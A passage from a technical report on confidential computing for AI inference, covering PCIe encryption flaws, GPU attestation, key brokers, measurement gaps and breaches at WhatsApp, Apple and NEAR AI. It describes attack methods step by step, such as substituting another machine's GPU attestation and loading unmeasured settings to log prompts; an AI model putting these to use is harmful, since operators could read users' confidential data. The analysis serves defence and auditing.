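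With direct access, the command queues could move into private memory, where the host could not read or change the pointers. Driver developers would also have fewer chances to leave something unencrypted by mistake, a risk Gu and colleagues see in the present design.

The drawback of direct access is that the VM has to trust the GPU more. At present, a GPU with malicious firmware can misuse whatever the VM sends it but cannot read the rest of the VM's memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur list this protection among the benefits of blocking device access. A GPU with direct access could read any private memory the VM opens to it, so a flaw in the GPU's firmware might expose data the VM never meant to send.

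Direct access needs support from the processor, the GPU and the guest operating system, and any PCIe switch between them must pass encrypted traffic through. Not all of these are ready. NVIDIA's white paper of August 2025 describes direct access as an option for Blackwell with suitable processors and software, but elsewhere places it "in the future". According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for driver 590 still list only staging buffers for Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, and its developers planned to add the rest later. On AMD systems, a customer can check the attestation report to see whether SEV-TIO is present.

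### Three flaws in the PCIe encryption standard

IDE encrypts each PCIe packet with AES-GCM and is meant to detect any packet that someone has altered, replayed or moved. In December 2025, CERT/CC confirmed three flaws in the standard itself (*Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification*, 2025). Four Intel employees, Arie Aharon, Makaram Raghunandan, Scott Constable and Shalini Sharma, discovered them, according to The Hacker News (2025).

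| Flaw | What the standard did not specify well enough | What might happen |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612 | The order of packets and the uniqueness of their tags | The receiver accepts packets that an attacker has replayed or reordered |
| CVE-2025-9613 | When a device may reuse the tag of a request that has timed out | A reply reaches the wrong security context |
| CVE-2025-9614 | How to clear old traffic when a device moves to a new owner | An old write takes effect in the new owner's session |

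The second flaw involves the tags a device uses to match replies to its read requests. Suppose a device sends a request with tag 5, and an attacker delays the reply until the request times out. The device then uses tag 5 for a different request. When the old reply arrives, its encryption is valid and its tag matches, so the device may accept it as the answer to the new request. *CVE-2025-9613 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, warns that a reply could even reach another security context this way.

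The third flaw matters to cloud companies, which reassign GPUs from one customer to the next. *CVE-2025-9614* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a device processing writes left over from the previous session during the new one. The flaw could appear in the handover even if each session were secure on its own.

A product can follow the original standard and still have these flaws, so conformance tests for that standard would not find them. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, has issued corrections and updated test procedures. Manufacturers have to build the corrections into hardware or firmware. CERT/CC warns that operating systems and applications may not detect an attack, because the encryption happens at a lower level.

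AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* gives the first flaw a severity score of 1.8 out of 10, while INCIBE gives the third 6.5 under an older version of the scoring system. AMD's score is low partly because the attacker needs high privileges on the machine. That requirement makes an attack less likely in an ordinary data centre, but in confidential computing the suspected attacker is the operator, who already has those privileges.

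Of the 25 organisations on CERT/CC's list, AMD and Intel are affected, four are not, and the status of the other 19 is unknown. NVIDIA is among the four but gave no explanation. Its hardware may handle these cases correctly, or its products may not have used the affected functions. The flaws don't weaken the channel that Gu's group studied, because today's staging buffers do not rely on IDE, but they will matter once operators switch to direct access.

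### Traffic between GPUs

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink and through switch chips called NVSwitches. For Hopper servers with eight GPUs and four switches, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all the GPUs and switches to a single confidential VM. NVIDIA says that attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

With Protected PCIe, the driver encrypts traffic between the VM and the GPUs, but traffic between the GPUs crosses NVLink in plaintext. NVIDIA dropped NVLink encryption to improve performance. Someone who tapped NVLink or a switch could read intermediate results and perhaps parts of the model. This requires physical access to the server, and the connections are much harder to reach than a memory module. Still, a customer who has read NVIDIA's claims about interposers might reasonably expect those claims to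 cover NVLink.

Hopper GPUs could exchange data more safely, though more slowly, if each pair agreed on its own encryption key. The sender would encrypt the data and place it in a small unprotected part of its own memory, and the receiver would copy and decrypt it. Gu and colleagues say secure transfers between GPUs require this method because one GPU cannot read another's protected memory.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware, but driver support came later. The NVIDIA (2025) release notes for driver 580, published in the same month as the white paper, list the Blackwell B200 only as a single GPU. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential VM with eight GPUs. NVIDIA replied that support would come in a later release, and a user later confirmed that eight B200s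 worked with driver 590. The thread also includes a claim that encryption runs at nearly the full speed of the link, but no measurements.

If an operator says only that a service runs on "confidential GPUs", a hospital therefore cannot tell how the GPUs exchange data. It would also need to know the GPU generation, the mode and the driver version. The white paper covers only Hopper and Blackwell, so its description of NVLink cannot be assumed to apply to Rubin, the next generation.

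## Proving that the attested CPU and GPU belong together

Before sending patient notes to a confidential GPU service, a hospital has to check at least two devices from different companies. Intel or AMD can confirm that a genuine processor is running the confidential VM, and NVIDIA can confirm that a GPU is genuine and has confidential mode turned on. Composite attestation combines both kinds of evidence into one result. But two valid reports don't prove that the attested VM is using the attested GPU, which the hospital also needs to know.

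### The fields in the two reports

The verifier first sends a nonce, a random number used only once. Signed evidence that contains the nonce must be new. On a TDX machine, software in the VM requests a report from the processor and can add 64 bytes of its own data, such as the nonce or the hash of a key. The software also passes a nonce to NVIDIA's driver, and the GPU signs that nonce together with its measurements. The verifier checks the signatures, certificates, nonces and measurements, and the relying party applies its policy to the result.

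Intel (2026) publishes a sample result for a TDX VM with NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. These are the fields that might link the processor to a GPU:

| Field | Evidence | What it shows | Does it link the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VM measurements | CPU | Which software the VM started | Only indirectly, if they cover the software that checks the GPU |
| Report data | CPU | Whatever the VM's software put there | Only if that software adds the GPU's identity and is honest |
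| Platform ID | CPU | Which physical machine signed | No, the GPU's evidence does not contain it |
| Device ID | GPU | Which GPU signed | No, the sample's processor section does not contain it |
| Firmware measurements | GPU | Which firmware the GPU runs | No |
| Nonce | Both | That the evidence is new | No, two machines can sign the same nonce |

### A substitution with two machines

Suppose an operator owns machines A and B. Machine A has a GPU in confidential mode. Machine B runs a genuine confidential VM, but its GPU is in normal mode, so the host can read the GPU's memory. The operator has also altered the program in B's VM that collects GPU evidence.

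1. The verifier sends the nonce *n* to machine B.
2. B's processor signs a report containing *n* and the VM's measurements.
3. The altered program forwards *n* to machine A, where the GPU signs *n* and its own firmware measurements.
4. Machine B returns both reports. The verifier finds two valid signatures, two correct nonces and approved GPU firmware, so it accepts.
5. The hospital sends its notes to B's VM, which passes them to B's unprotected GPU, and the operator reads them there.

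A longer nonce would not help, because A's GPU signs any nonce it receives. Requiring the hash of the GPU's certificate in B's report data would not help either, because the altered program would supply the hash of A's certificate.

The verifier could have caught this by checking the software in B's VM. If the verifier's reference values cover the driver and the program that collects the evidence, the operator's change appears in B's measurements. Unaltered software would authenticate the GPU over SPDM and send the notes only through the encrypted session with that GPU. The link between processor and GPU therefore depends on the measured software in the VM. An attacker who can forge the processor's evidence can also get around this check, because the verifier then has no reliable information about that software.

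### TEE.fail's borrowed GPU report

*TEE.fail* demonstrated an attack on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running Docker containers in TDX. The attackers forged TDX reports with an Intel attestation key extracted over the memory bus and presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications that relied on dstack, a host for Jupyter programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without TEE protection.

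According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, the attack worked because NVIDIA's attestation reports are not bound to a specific VM. The attackers could use a valid report from a GPU they ran themselves, and none of the steps they describe required breaking the GPU's own protection.

Phala's *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter* says that over the SPDM channel, the GPU "receives confirmation it's talking to a trusted, attested CPU enclave". Even if the GPU did receive such confirmation, a remote client could not learn from the GPU's report which enclave it was.

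The attack required physical access to one TDX machine and control of its operating system. TDX needs at least eight memory modules, but the researchers' interposer could observe only one memory channel, so they modified the kernel to place the relevant data on that channel. They recovered the key from a single signing operation. An attacker who has the key needs no interposer or working TEE on the machine that runs a victim's workload. They need only a genuine GPU that will sign the verifier's nonce, and they could presumably rent one.

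Both applications used the same toolkit, so the demonstration doesn't show that every verifier would accept a borrowed report. But the link between the CPU and GPU is missing from NVIDIA's evidence, so other services have the same problem unless they add their own check.

### Intel's combined token

Intel Trust Authority, Intel's online verification service, offers composite attestation for TDX VMs with NVIDIA GPUs. Its client software collects evidence from the processor and the GPU separately and submits them together. Intel verifies the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. Intel includes NVIDIA's result in its own signed token, which can cover up to eight GPUs.

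The signature binds the two results to each other, so nobody can replace one afterwards without detection, but it does not bind the devices themselves. Intel describes the evidence as independent and allows the GPU to be in a "local or remote" server, as long as the GPU's driver runs on that server. Intel's design therefore permits a GPU in another machine, as in the substitution example.

Intel's sample policies check whether each GPU passed and which model, firmware and driver it has, but none checks whether a GPU is in the same machine as the processor. A customer could add this check by keeping an inventory of which GPUs are in which machine, because the sample token contains an ID for each. The inventory would have to come from someone who knows what is in the data centre, usually the operator.

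A relying party already trusts Intel and NVIDIA to sign evidence for their hardware, and now must also trust their online services to verify that evidence correctly and stay available. If NVIDIA's service fails, Intel issues no token, and a long delay can make the nonce expire. Intel's optional local verifier avoids sending each request to NVIDIA but still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. Intel gives no timings for composite attestation. The sample token is valid for five minutes.

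The customer's policy also matters because a token can report problems without rejecting the machine. Intel's sample token marks the GPUs as passing but the TDX platform as "OutOfDate", and lists six security advisories for it. A policy that checks only NVIDIA's overall result would accept this token.

### Joining the reports by hand on Google Cloud

Intel's composite method did not work when CENSUS, a Greek security company, tested it on Google Cloud. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes the test, which used an early-access service combining TDX VMs with H100 GPUs. CENSUS attributes the failure to compatibility problems, which Intel may have fixed since. By June 2026, Intel listed support for "certain" cloud providers without naming them.

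CENSUS joined the two attestations itself:

1. The client sends a nonce. A server program in the VM creates a key pair and a certificate, then puts the nonce and the certificate's hash in the processor's report.
2. The client verifies the report, including the VM's measurements, the nonce and the hash.
3. The client opens a TLS connection and checks that the server presents the same certificate. The server program confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode and ready, runs GPU attestation and returns NVIDIA's token.
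4. The client checks the token against its policy and uploads its workload through the same server.

The certificate assures the client that the GPU token came from the attested VM, but the client still relies on the server program to attest the GPU that will do the work. The program also chooses the GPU's nonce, so the client can't tell for itself whether the GPU evidence is new. These weaknesses are serious only if the VM's measurements don't cover the server program, because an altered program could then return an old token or one from another machine.

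CENSUS found a similar gap in the attestation of the driver. The GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads but does not show that the driver itself can be trusted. A malicious driver could interfere with the SPDM session or the encryption. CENSUS recommends checking the driver through the VM's own attestation, for example with Linux's tools for measuring files or verifying the root file system. The GPU's report also does not show whether the GPU is in its ready state.

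Some of the processor's evidence was hard to verify independently. CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave, the program that signs TDX reports, from source and got the same hash as Intel's version. It found no comparable way to rebuild the TDX module, and Google did not publish the source code of the VM's firmware. CENSUS also reported a bug in Intel's verification service and advises clients to compare each token with the original evidence, because otherwise they are trusting the service instead of the hardware.

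CENSUS also had operational problems. Installing NVIDIA driver 565 instead of the recommended 550 crashed the VM's kernel. CENSUS also could not turn on the feature that divides one H100 among several customers, and did not find out why. Setting up a machine took about 20 minutes, but the evaluation does not report how long attestation took. These results come from a preview service in April 2025, so the driver problems in particular may no longer apply. However, the GPU's report does not cover the driver, and updating the driver alone would not change that.

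### A draft token format for Azure

A customer who uses several verifiers may get a different result format from each. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA propose a common format for TDX VMs with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft Azure. The format is a token with separate results for the TDX platform, the guest VM and each GPU. They expect a relying party to release secrets only if the verifier has established that every component is trustworthy and bound to the others.

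The format has an optional field, *ear_all_submods_bound*, where a verifier can record the link that is missing from Intel's token. Its value can be "true", "false" or "unknown". Kostal and colleagues do not specify how a verifier should establish that the components belong together, so a relying party that sees "true" has to trust whatever method the verifier used. It also has to trust Microsoft's appraisal policy for the guest VM.

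Another field records the purpose of the GPU's attestation, because a GPU can produce evidence both for the VM that uses it and for whoever manages the infrastructure. Checking this field would stop an operator from passing off management evidence as evidence from a confidential VM, but it would not prevent the substitution described above, where A's GPU is also in confidential mode.

The design assumes that the machine's components stay the same after setup, so the operator must block any attempt to add a GPU while the VM is running. The sample token is valid for eight hours and would not show a change made during that time. The design also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct connections such as NVLink. This excludes the usual way of running a model too large for one GPU, even though Blackwell can encrypt those connections.

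The sample token has an overall status of "affirming" and marks the components as bound, although the TDX platform is again "OutOfDate". The values are only illustrative, but they show that a token can have a positive overall status while the platform lacks security updates. Kostal and colleagues report no implementation or performance results. The proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF, and this version expires on 22 November 2026.

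### Tying the VM to a data centre

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, distinguishes attestation of a machine's software from an endorsement of who has physical custody of the machine. The TEE.fail attack succeeded because the verifier had only the software attestation. After the attack was disclosed, several blockchain projects began verifying processors' locations or accepting only processors on a list.

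*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Data Center Execution Assurance. It combines the VM's evidence with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records and signs measurements of the software a machine starts. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM, so the TPM's signature can show that the machine is in that provider's data centre.

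Checking the TPM's evidence separately would leave room for what Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match proxy attack. The attacker runs the confidential VM on their own hardware but forwards its TPM requests to an honest machine in the cloud. Both signatures are valid, as in the GPU example, but they come from different machines. On a bare-metal server, which a customer rents without the provider's hypervisor, the proposed defence works as follows:

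1. Intel's measured-launch feature, TXT, records the hypervisor and the virtual TPM software in two registers of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public key.
3. The confidential VM puts the same hash in its TDX report.
4. The verifier checks both chains of certificates, the nonces and the key's hash. It also compares the boot measurements in the TDX report with those from the virtual TPM.

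In an ordinary managed VM, the provider runs the virtual TPM and issues its certificate, so the link depends on the provider's honesty. Rezabek (2026) notes that parts of this arrangement already exist. Google signs certificates for its virtual TPMs, and an Azure service validates TEE evidence and issues tokens.

Rezabek and colleagues prove within the universal composability framework that their protocol behaves like an ideal TEE that can attest to its location, even if the host's software is hostile. The proof assumes that the cloud provider does not tamper with its own machines. They argue that a provider would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain from such an attack. The proof may be enough for a hospital that worries about a small AI company running its own servers, but it is much less useful if the hospital fears that the cloud provider's technicians might install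 an interposer.

The protocol also needs a reliable way to tell that the TPM and the processor are in the same machine. Two machines with identical software produce identical boot measurements, as Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge, so matching values do not identify a machine. The proof assumes that attackers cannot forge hardware signatures, but an attacker with a key stolen through TEE.fail can. They could presumably rent a cloud server and put the hash of its virtual TPM's key in a forged TDX report. To detect this, the verifier would have to check the hardware ID in the TDX evidence against a list of the processors in the provider's data centres. Rezabek and colleagues mention such lists but say it may be difficult to persuade providers to publish them.

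The cost in time is modest. They ran each operation 500 times:

| Step | Managed VM | Bare-metal server |
|---|---|---|
| TPM evidence | 0.3 s | 0.55 s |
| TDX evidence | 0.05 s | 1.1 s |
| Comparing measurements | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Sum | 0.55 s | 1.85 s |

The stated total of about 0.6 seconds fits the managed VM but not the bare-metal server, where the method offers the most protection. Collecting the TPM and TDX evidence in parallel would reduce the bare-metal time to about 1.3 seconds. Either delay is small if a client checks once per session.

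Few customers could currently use the full method. Rezabek and colleagues compared five cloud companies, and only Google fully supported both the managed and the bare-metal version with TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the runtime measurements the protocol needs. Azure places an extra software layer beneath the guest, and that layer's measurements may not correspond to those in the TDX report.

The protocol also omits GPU evidence. If the protocol establishes that a genuine VM with approved software is running in a data centre, that software can authenticate the GPU before sending it any data. Rezabek and colleagues did not test this combination, so the overhead and security of a complete chain from TPM to VM to GPU remain unknown.

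## What the measurements say about the software, and who releases the keys

The link between processor and GPU holds only if approved software is running in the confidential VM. A verifier identifies that software from a few hashes in the processor's evidence, and a key broker may release the key to a model's weights if those hashes match the approved values. But an operator can sometimes change how a service behaves without changing any of the hashes.

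### Measurement at launch and at run time

When a confidential VM starts, trusted firmware on the processor hashes the initial contents of the VM's memory. The result, called the launch measurement, covers at least the VM's boot firmware. On AMD processors, it can also cover the kernel, its command line and the initial file system, if the boot firmware contains their hashes. Nobody can change the launch measurement while the VM is running.

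Anything that loads later needs a run-time measurement. Intel TDX has registers for this, which software can extend but not overwrite:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(x))

Here, x is the new component, H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values. If a VM loads a driver and then a serving program, the final value depends on both and on their order. A malicious program can't remove its own entry, because only a restart resets the register. However, an earlier program has to measure x before running it, and the register has no record of anything that program skips. SEV-SNP has no such registers, so AMD systems need a substitute such as a virtual TPM.

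### From the guest image to the container

NVIDIA's reference design uses Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs each Kubernetes pod (a group of one or more containers) in its own confidential VM. Every customer can use the same guest image, so the launch measurement does not identify the customer's container. Speakers at FOSDEM, a free-software conference, described the solution, which is to put each workload's settings in a separate document, called initdata, and include that document's hash in the processor's signed evidence. The hash goes in the HOSTDATA field on AMD processors and the MRCONFIGID field on Intel processors.

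The most important part of the initdata is a policy for the Kata agent, the program inside the VM that starts containers when the host asks it to. Edgeless Systems' *Policies* explains how this works in Contrast, the company's product for confidential Kubernetes deployments:

1. On a trusted computer, the workload's owner runs a tool that reads the pod's specification. It writes a policy listing the permitted image digest (the hash of the container image), command-line arguments and environment variables.
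2. The host's Kata software hashes the initdata document and puts the hash in HOSTDATA or MRCONFIGID when it starts the VM.
3. A program inside the VM checks that the document matches the hash and gives the policy to the Kata agent.
4. The agent checks each request from the host against the policy.
5. The verifier checks that the hash is on the owner's approved list.

The untrusted host calculates the hash in step 2, but it can't swap the document undetected. If it keeps the approved hash, the check in step 3 fails. If it also changes the hash, the verifier rejects the new one in step 5.

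This protection depends on a strict policy. *Chapter 3. Configure*, in Red Hat's documentation, warns that the default policy is permissive and unsuitable for production. At a minimum, customers must disable ExecProcessRequest to close the *kubectl exec* route that Schambach and colleagues warned about.

### How the key broker decides

The project's key broker is called Trustee. Red Hat (2026) points out that because initdata is part of the attested state, the owner can make the release of a secret depend on it. For a pod with a confidential GPU, Red Hat describes the exchange as follows:

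1. A client inside the VM contacts the broker and receives a challenge.
2. The client collects evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends both to the broker.
3. Trustee's attestation service verifies the processor's evidence itself and sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's online service.
4. The attestation service applies a policy for each device, comparing the evidence with reference values where the policy requires them, and issues a token.
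5. The client requests a specific key. The broker applies a second policy to the token and either returns the key or refuses.

The list of reference values is empty by default, so the model owner has to fill it. Red Hat provides a tool that calculates the values from the initdata, the software version and the kernel's command line. A match shows that the owner approved the settings, but they may still be unsafe. In Red Hat's example, the approved settings include a kernel option that makes attestation tokens easier to inspect. Red Hat warns that this option can expose a workload to attack and is not meant for production.

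Even a positive token covers only some aspects of the machine. Red Hat's sample gives the processor an overall status of "affirming", but of the eight categories in the token, only hardware, configuration and executables have a positive rating. The other five, including the file system, are set to 0, which means the verifier makes no claim about them.

Whoever controls the broker's policies decides which software gets the weights, so the broker is part of the trusted computing base. An operator that runs the broker on an ordinary server can approve its own software. The model owner can prevent this by running the broker elsewhere or by putting it in a confidential VM that the owner can attest, as in Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*.

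### What escapes measurement

| Input | Why the hashes may miss it | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware tables from the hypervisor | The guest reads them at boot, but the launch measurement may leave them out | Check them during a measured boot |
| Environment variables | They may arrive after launch | Reject any that the owner did not approve |
| Command-line options | The guest image is the same whatever options the container receives | List them in the policy |
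| Container policy | A generic image may contain a permissive default | Put a strict policy in the initdata and verify its hash |
| Mounted settings files | The policy may allow the folder without checking its contents | Check a hash or signature inside the VM |
| Weights and code fetched later | They were not in the VM at launch | Check each download against an approved hash |

The first two gaps appeared in WhatsApp's AI service, which runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The security company Trail of Bits audited the service before launch, and its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes configuration files that the system loaded after taking its measurement. An insider at Meta could have used one to set LD_PRELOAD, an environment variable that makes Linux load an extra library into a program. That library could have copied every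 message while the attestation remained valid. Meta now restricts the characters in environment variables and blocks dangerous names.

The hypervisor also supplied unmeasured ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. A false table could describe a device with access to the VM's protected memory, and the guest would grant that access during boot. Meta fixed this with a bootloader that verifies the tables, so tampering changes the measurement.

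Confidential AI had a broader version of the problem because its system puts a whole Kubernetes node in one confidential VM. Two pods on the same node have the same launch measurement even if they run different containers. If the broker relied on that measurement alone, any pod could fetch another pod's secrets. The company therefore added a separate identity for each workload, so the same image run with different arguments does not receive the key.

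Model weights are usually too large to include in the guest image, so the VM fetches them encrypted. An approved argument such as "--model=/weights" specifies the path the server loads from but not the contents of the files there. Encryption hides the weights from the host but doesn't necessarily stop the host from changing them. Trail of Bits has disclosed flaws in confidential systems that use LUKS2, a Linux disk-encryption format. The flaws let attackers with disk access extract confidential data and modify what was stored.

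### Worked example: one changed option

Suppose a model owner has approved a container that serves a model with prompt logging turned off. The operator wants the same container to write every prompt to a log that the operator can read. The result depends on how the operator makes the change:

| What the operator does | Launch measurement | Initdata hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the logging option to the start request, with a strict policy in place | Same | Same | The agent refuses to start the container |
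| Adds the option and changes the policy to allow it | Same | Different | The container starts, but the broker withholds the key |
| Adds the option under an approved permissive policy | Same | Same | The server gets the key and logs prompts |
| Turns logging on in a mounted settings file that the policy does not check | Same | Same | The server gets the key and logs prompts |
| Removes an environment variable that turned logging off | Same | Same | The server may get the key and log prompts |

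The launch measurement stays the same in every row because the guest image hasn't changed. The second row also assumes that the broker compares the initdata hash with an approved value.

The last two rows reflect limits of Contrast that Edgeless Systems acknowledges. Contrast's policies block extra variables, but the host can omit a variable that was in the original specification. The policies also don't check the integrity of mounted volumes other than the container's root file system. The host can also leave out an entire container, which would be a problem if that container filtered or encrypted the logs. A cautious developer would therefore make the server refuse to start when a security setting is missing.

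### Flaws in the policy and the broker

A strict policy helps only if the agent enforces it correctly. OSV's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026) describes a serious failure in Kata Containers 3.4.0 to 3.28.0. The host legitimately copies some files into a shared folder in the guest. A malicious host could create a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) in that folder, then copy data through it into the container's image. After a restart, the container might run the attacker's program even though its image digest was still on the approved list. CVELogic's *Kata Container has CopyFile Policy Subversion via Symlinks* credits three people who found the flaw independently, so it was probably not hard to find. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026), the flaw affected Confidential Containers from version 0.9.0 until version 0.20.0 fixed it.

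Two more flaws in the same boundary followed in August 2026. According to a report published by Openwall (2026), automatically generated policies checked mounts and storage too loosely, so a malicious host could supply content of its choice. OSV's *CVE-2026-64676* (2026) describes two memory-management functions that skipped the policy check. This second flaw had a more limited effect because the feature is off by default, as CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-64676* notes.

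In Kata versions before 3.27.0, a user inside a container on the Cloud Hypervisor platform could modify the guest's file system and gain full control of the VM, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24834* (2026). The launch measurement would not show the change, because it happened after launch.

Trustee had a simpler flaw. Before version 0.15.0, it did not check for administrator rights when a client changed the attestation policy, so any client could change it (OSV's *CVE-2025-61779* (2025)). The severity score of 8.7 out of 10 assumes no loss of confidentiality. That seems to understate the risk for a key broker, because an attacker who weakened the policy could presumably get keys released to unapproved software.

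These advisories describe possible attacks and report no use of the flaw against a live AI service. But they show why a customer can't treat an approved initdata hash as proof that the host has followed the policy.

### Updates, rollback and revocation

The Kata agent is part of the guest image, so a version with a security fix has a new launch measurement. If the fix also changes how the tool generates policies, the owner has to regenerate them and approve a new initdata hash. An update then has four steps:

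1. The owner builds or checks the new image and calculates its reference values.
2. The owner adds them to the broker's list.
3. The operator restarts the service with the new image.
4. The owner removes the old values.

Between steps 2 and 4, the broker accepts both versions so that an operator can update machines one at a time. During this period, a malicious operator can keep starting the vulnerable version, which is a rollback attack. The old image passes because its measurement is still genuine, so only step 4 prevents the attack.

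Removing a reference value doesn't take a key away from a VM that already has it. The owner also has to make the operator restart old machines, or use short-lived keys that the VM must renew through a new attestation. If an attacker has extracted a key, the owner can re-encrypt the weights with a new one, but anyone who kept the old key and a copy of the old encrypted weights can still decrypt that copy.

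NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the operator to register the image's digest before the broker releases production keys. It also sets minimum versions, such as SEV-SNP firmware 1.55 and NVIDIA driver 580. Its validation section has a field for positive and negative tests, but the example lists only positive ones, which check that the VM boots, attestation passes, the broker releases a test key and the model answers. A broker that released keys to every machine would pass all of these. An operator should also test that the broker refuses altered or old images.

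Processor patches need similar enforcement. WhatsApp's client checked AMD's patch level but relied on the firmware's own report, so compromised old firmware could have reported a current level. Trail of Bits reports that Meta now compares the level with AMD's signed certificate for the processor and sets the minimum in the WhatsApp client's source code. Meta's servers can't lower that minimum, but raising it requires an app update, and people who don't install the update keep the old minimum.

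Before a patch is enforced, therefore, AMD has to release it, the server maker has to package it, the operator has to install it and the relying party has to require it. If the relying party raises the minimum too early, it rejects machines that are still waiting for the patch. If it waits for public advice, it may wait months. AMD published its bulletin on Fabricked about four months after releasing the last patches. Cached data can add to the delay. NVIDIA's template lets a site use a local copy of the data for checking GPUs, so a revoked certificate may remain acceptable until someone refreshes the copy. Nobody appears to have measured how long the whole process takes in AI services.

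### Public logs and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A model owner can maintain a list of approved hashes, but an ordinary phone user can't judge whether a new hash belongs to safe software. Apple addresses this with a public log for Private Cloud Compute, the service it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple commits to publishing the measurements of all code that runs on the servers. The user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log.

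The log is append-only, so Apple can add a release but cannot remove one without detection. Logs of this kind usually combine all their entries into one hash. Someone who saved an earlier hash can then check that the current log still contains every old entry. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers perform this consistency check, download the software and run a release on their own Mac.

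This makes secret changes riskier. If Apple wanted its servers to run a version that stored prompts, it would have to log that version before users' devices would accept it, and the entry would remain as evidence. Outsiders could also notice an unexplained release or one whose software Apple never published. But the log doesn't stop a device from using a release nobody has examined. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, or less if a relevant update comes out sooner, so a malicious release could run for weeks before researchers could inspect it.

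A log also can't make the published software secure. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in *darwin-init*, the program that sets up a server during boot. A researcher named Drinor found it with Apple's tools. When *darwin-init* unpacked an archive, it joined each file's name to the destination folder without checking the name. An attacker could use a name containing ".." to get out of that folder and write files anywhere with full privileges. Two checks could have prevented this, but one was an empty function in the published source code. The other, a hash of the archive, was optional, and an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out.

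Drinor used the flaw to send a server's telemetry, including data about its AI processing, to a machine he controlled. He did this in Apple's simulated environment, and redirecting telemetry is not the same as reading every prompt. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), Apple makes the more limited claim that an attacker with a privileged position on the network might be able to "leak sensitive information". Apple fixed the flaw and paid $150,000 for the report. Publication worked as intended because an outsider found a flaw Apple had missed, but until the fix, devices would have accepted servers running the flawed release.

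*Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, from flyingpenguin, objects that Apple does not offer reproducible builds, which would let anyone compile the source code and get exactly the same program as the vendor. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that Apple's published source produced the software on its servers. The objection is correct, but researchers can still examine the published binaries, which the log identifies. This is harder than reading source code, and a well-hidden backdoor would be easier to miss. WhatsApp has a similar problem, since Trail of Bits found that fully reproducing its VM images remained difficult.

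A company that keeps its own log could show researchers one version and a targeted user another, unless the researchers and the user compare the log's hashes. For WhatsApp, the internet company Cloudflare keeps the log of VM images and of hashes of the prompts given to the language model (NCC Group, 2025). WhatsApp's client checks the server's measurements against Cloudflare's log before it connects, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). Meta would therefore need Cloudflare's help, or a flaw in Cloudflare's systems, to show different users different logs.

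In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a second append-only record, which lists all the Google hardware in the service. A verifier could use this record as its list of known processors to catch stolen attestation keys. For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen Intel key should not be enough to pass this check. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so it is unclear which applied from the start.

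## Model-serving software inside the protected boundary

A measurement identifies a program but does not show whether it has bugs. In November 2026, an attacker broke into a server at NEAR AI, a company that offers confidential AI services, through a flaw in SGLang, the server's open-source model-serving software. According to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026), the attacker could run code on the server and could have observed requests being processed on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI found no sign of access to stored conversations. It said confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

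Attestation could not have prevented this break-in. A vulnerable version of SGLang has a genuine hash, just as a fixed version does, and code that an attacker runs after launch does not change the launch measurement. A new customer who checked the server's attestation evidence during the break-in would probably have seen approved software. The Block does not identify the flaw, so it is unclear whether a fix already existed.

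Confidential computing can also make a break-in harder to notice. A cloud company can look for intruders in an ordinary VM by examining its memory from outside, but a confidential VM blocks this. Monitoring has to run inside the VM instead, and its logs may contain secrets. NEAR AI's logs exposed two customers' API keys.

### The parts of a serving system

Model-serving software consists of several programs that pass each request from one to the next. Each program trusts the others in ways that made sense when one company controlled the whole machine.

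| Part | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Request front end | Receives requests, checks the customer's key and decodes text, images or video | Its decoders can handle any file safely |
| Scheduler | Groups requests into batches and assigns them to workers | Instructions come only from the front end |
| Worker processes | Run the model on the GPUs | Messages come only from the scheduler and other workers |
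| Model loader | Reads the weights and settings at startup | The model's files contain no hostile code |
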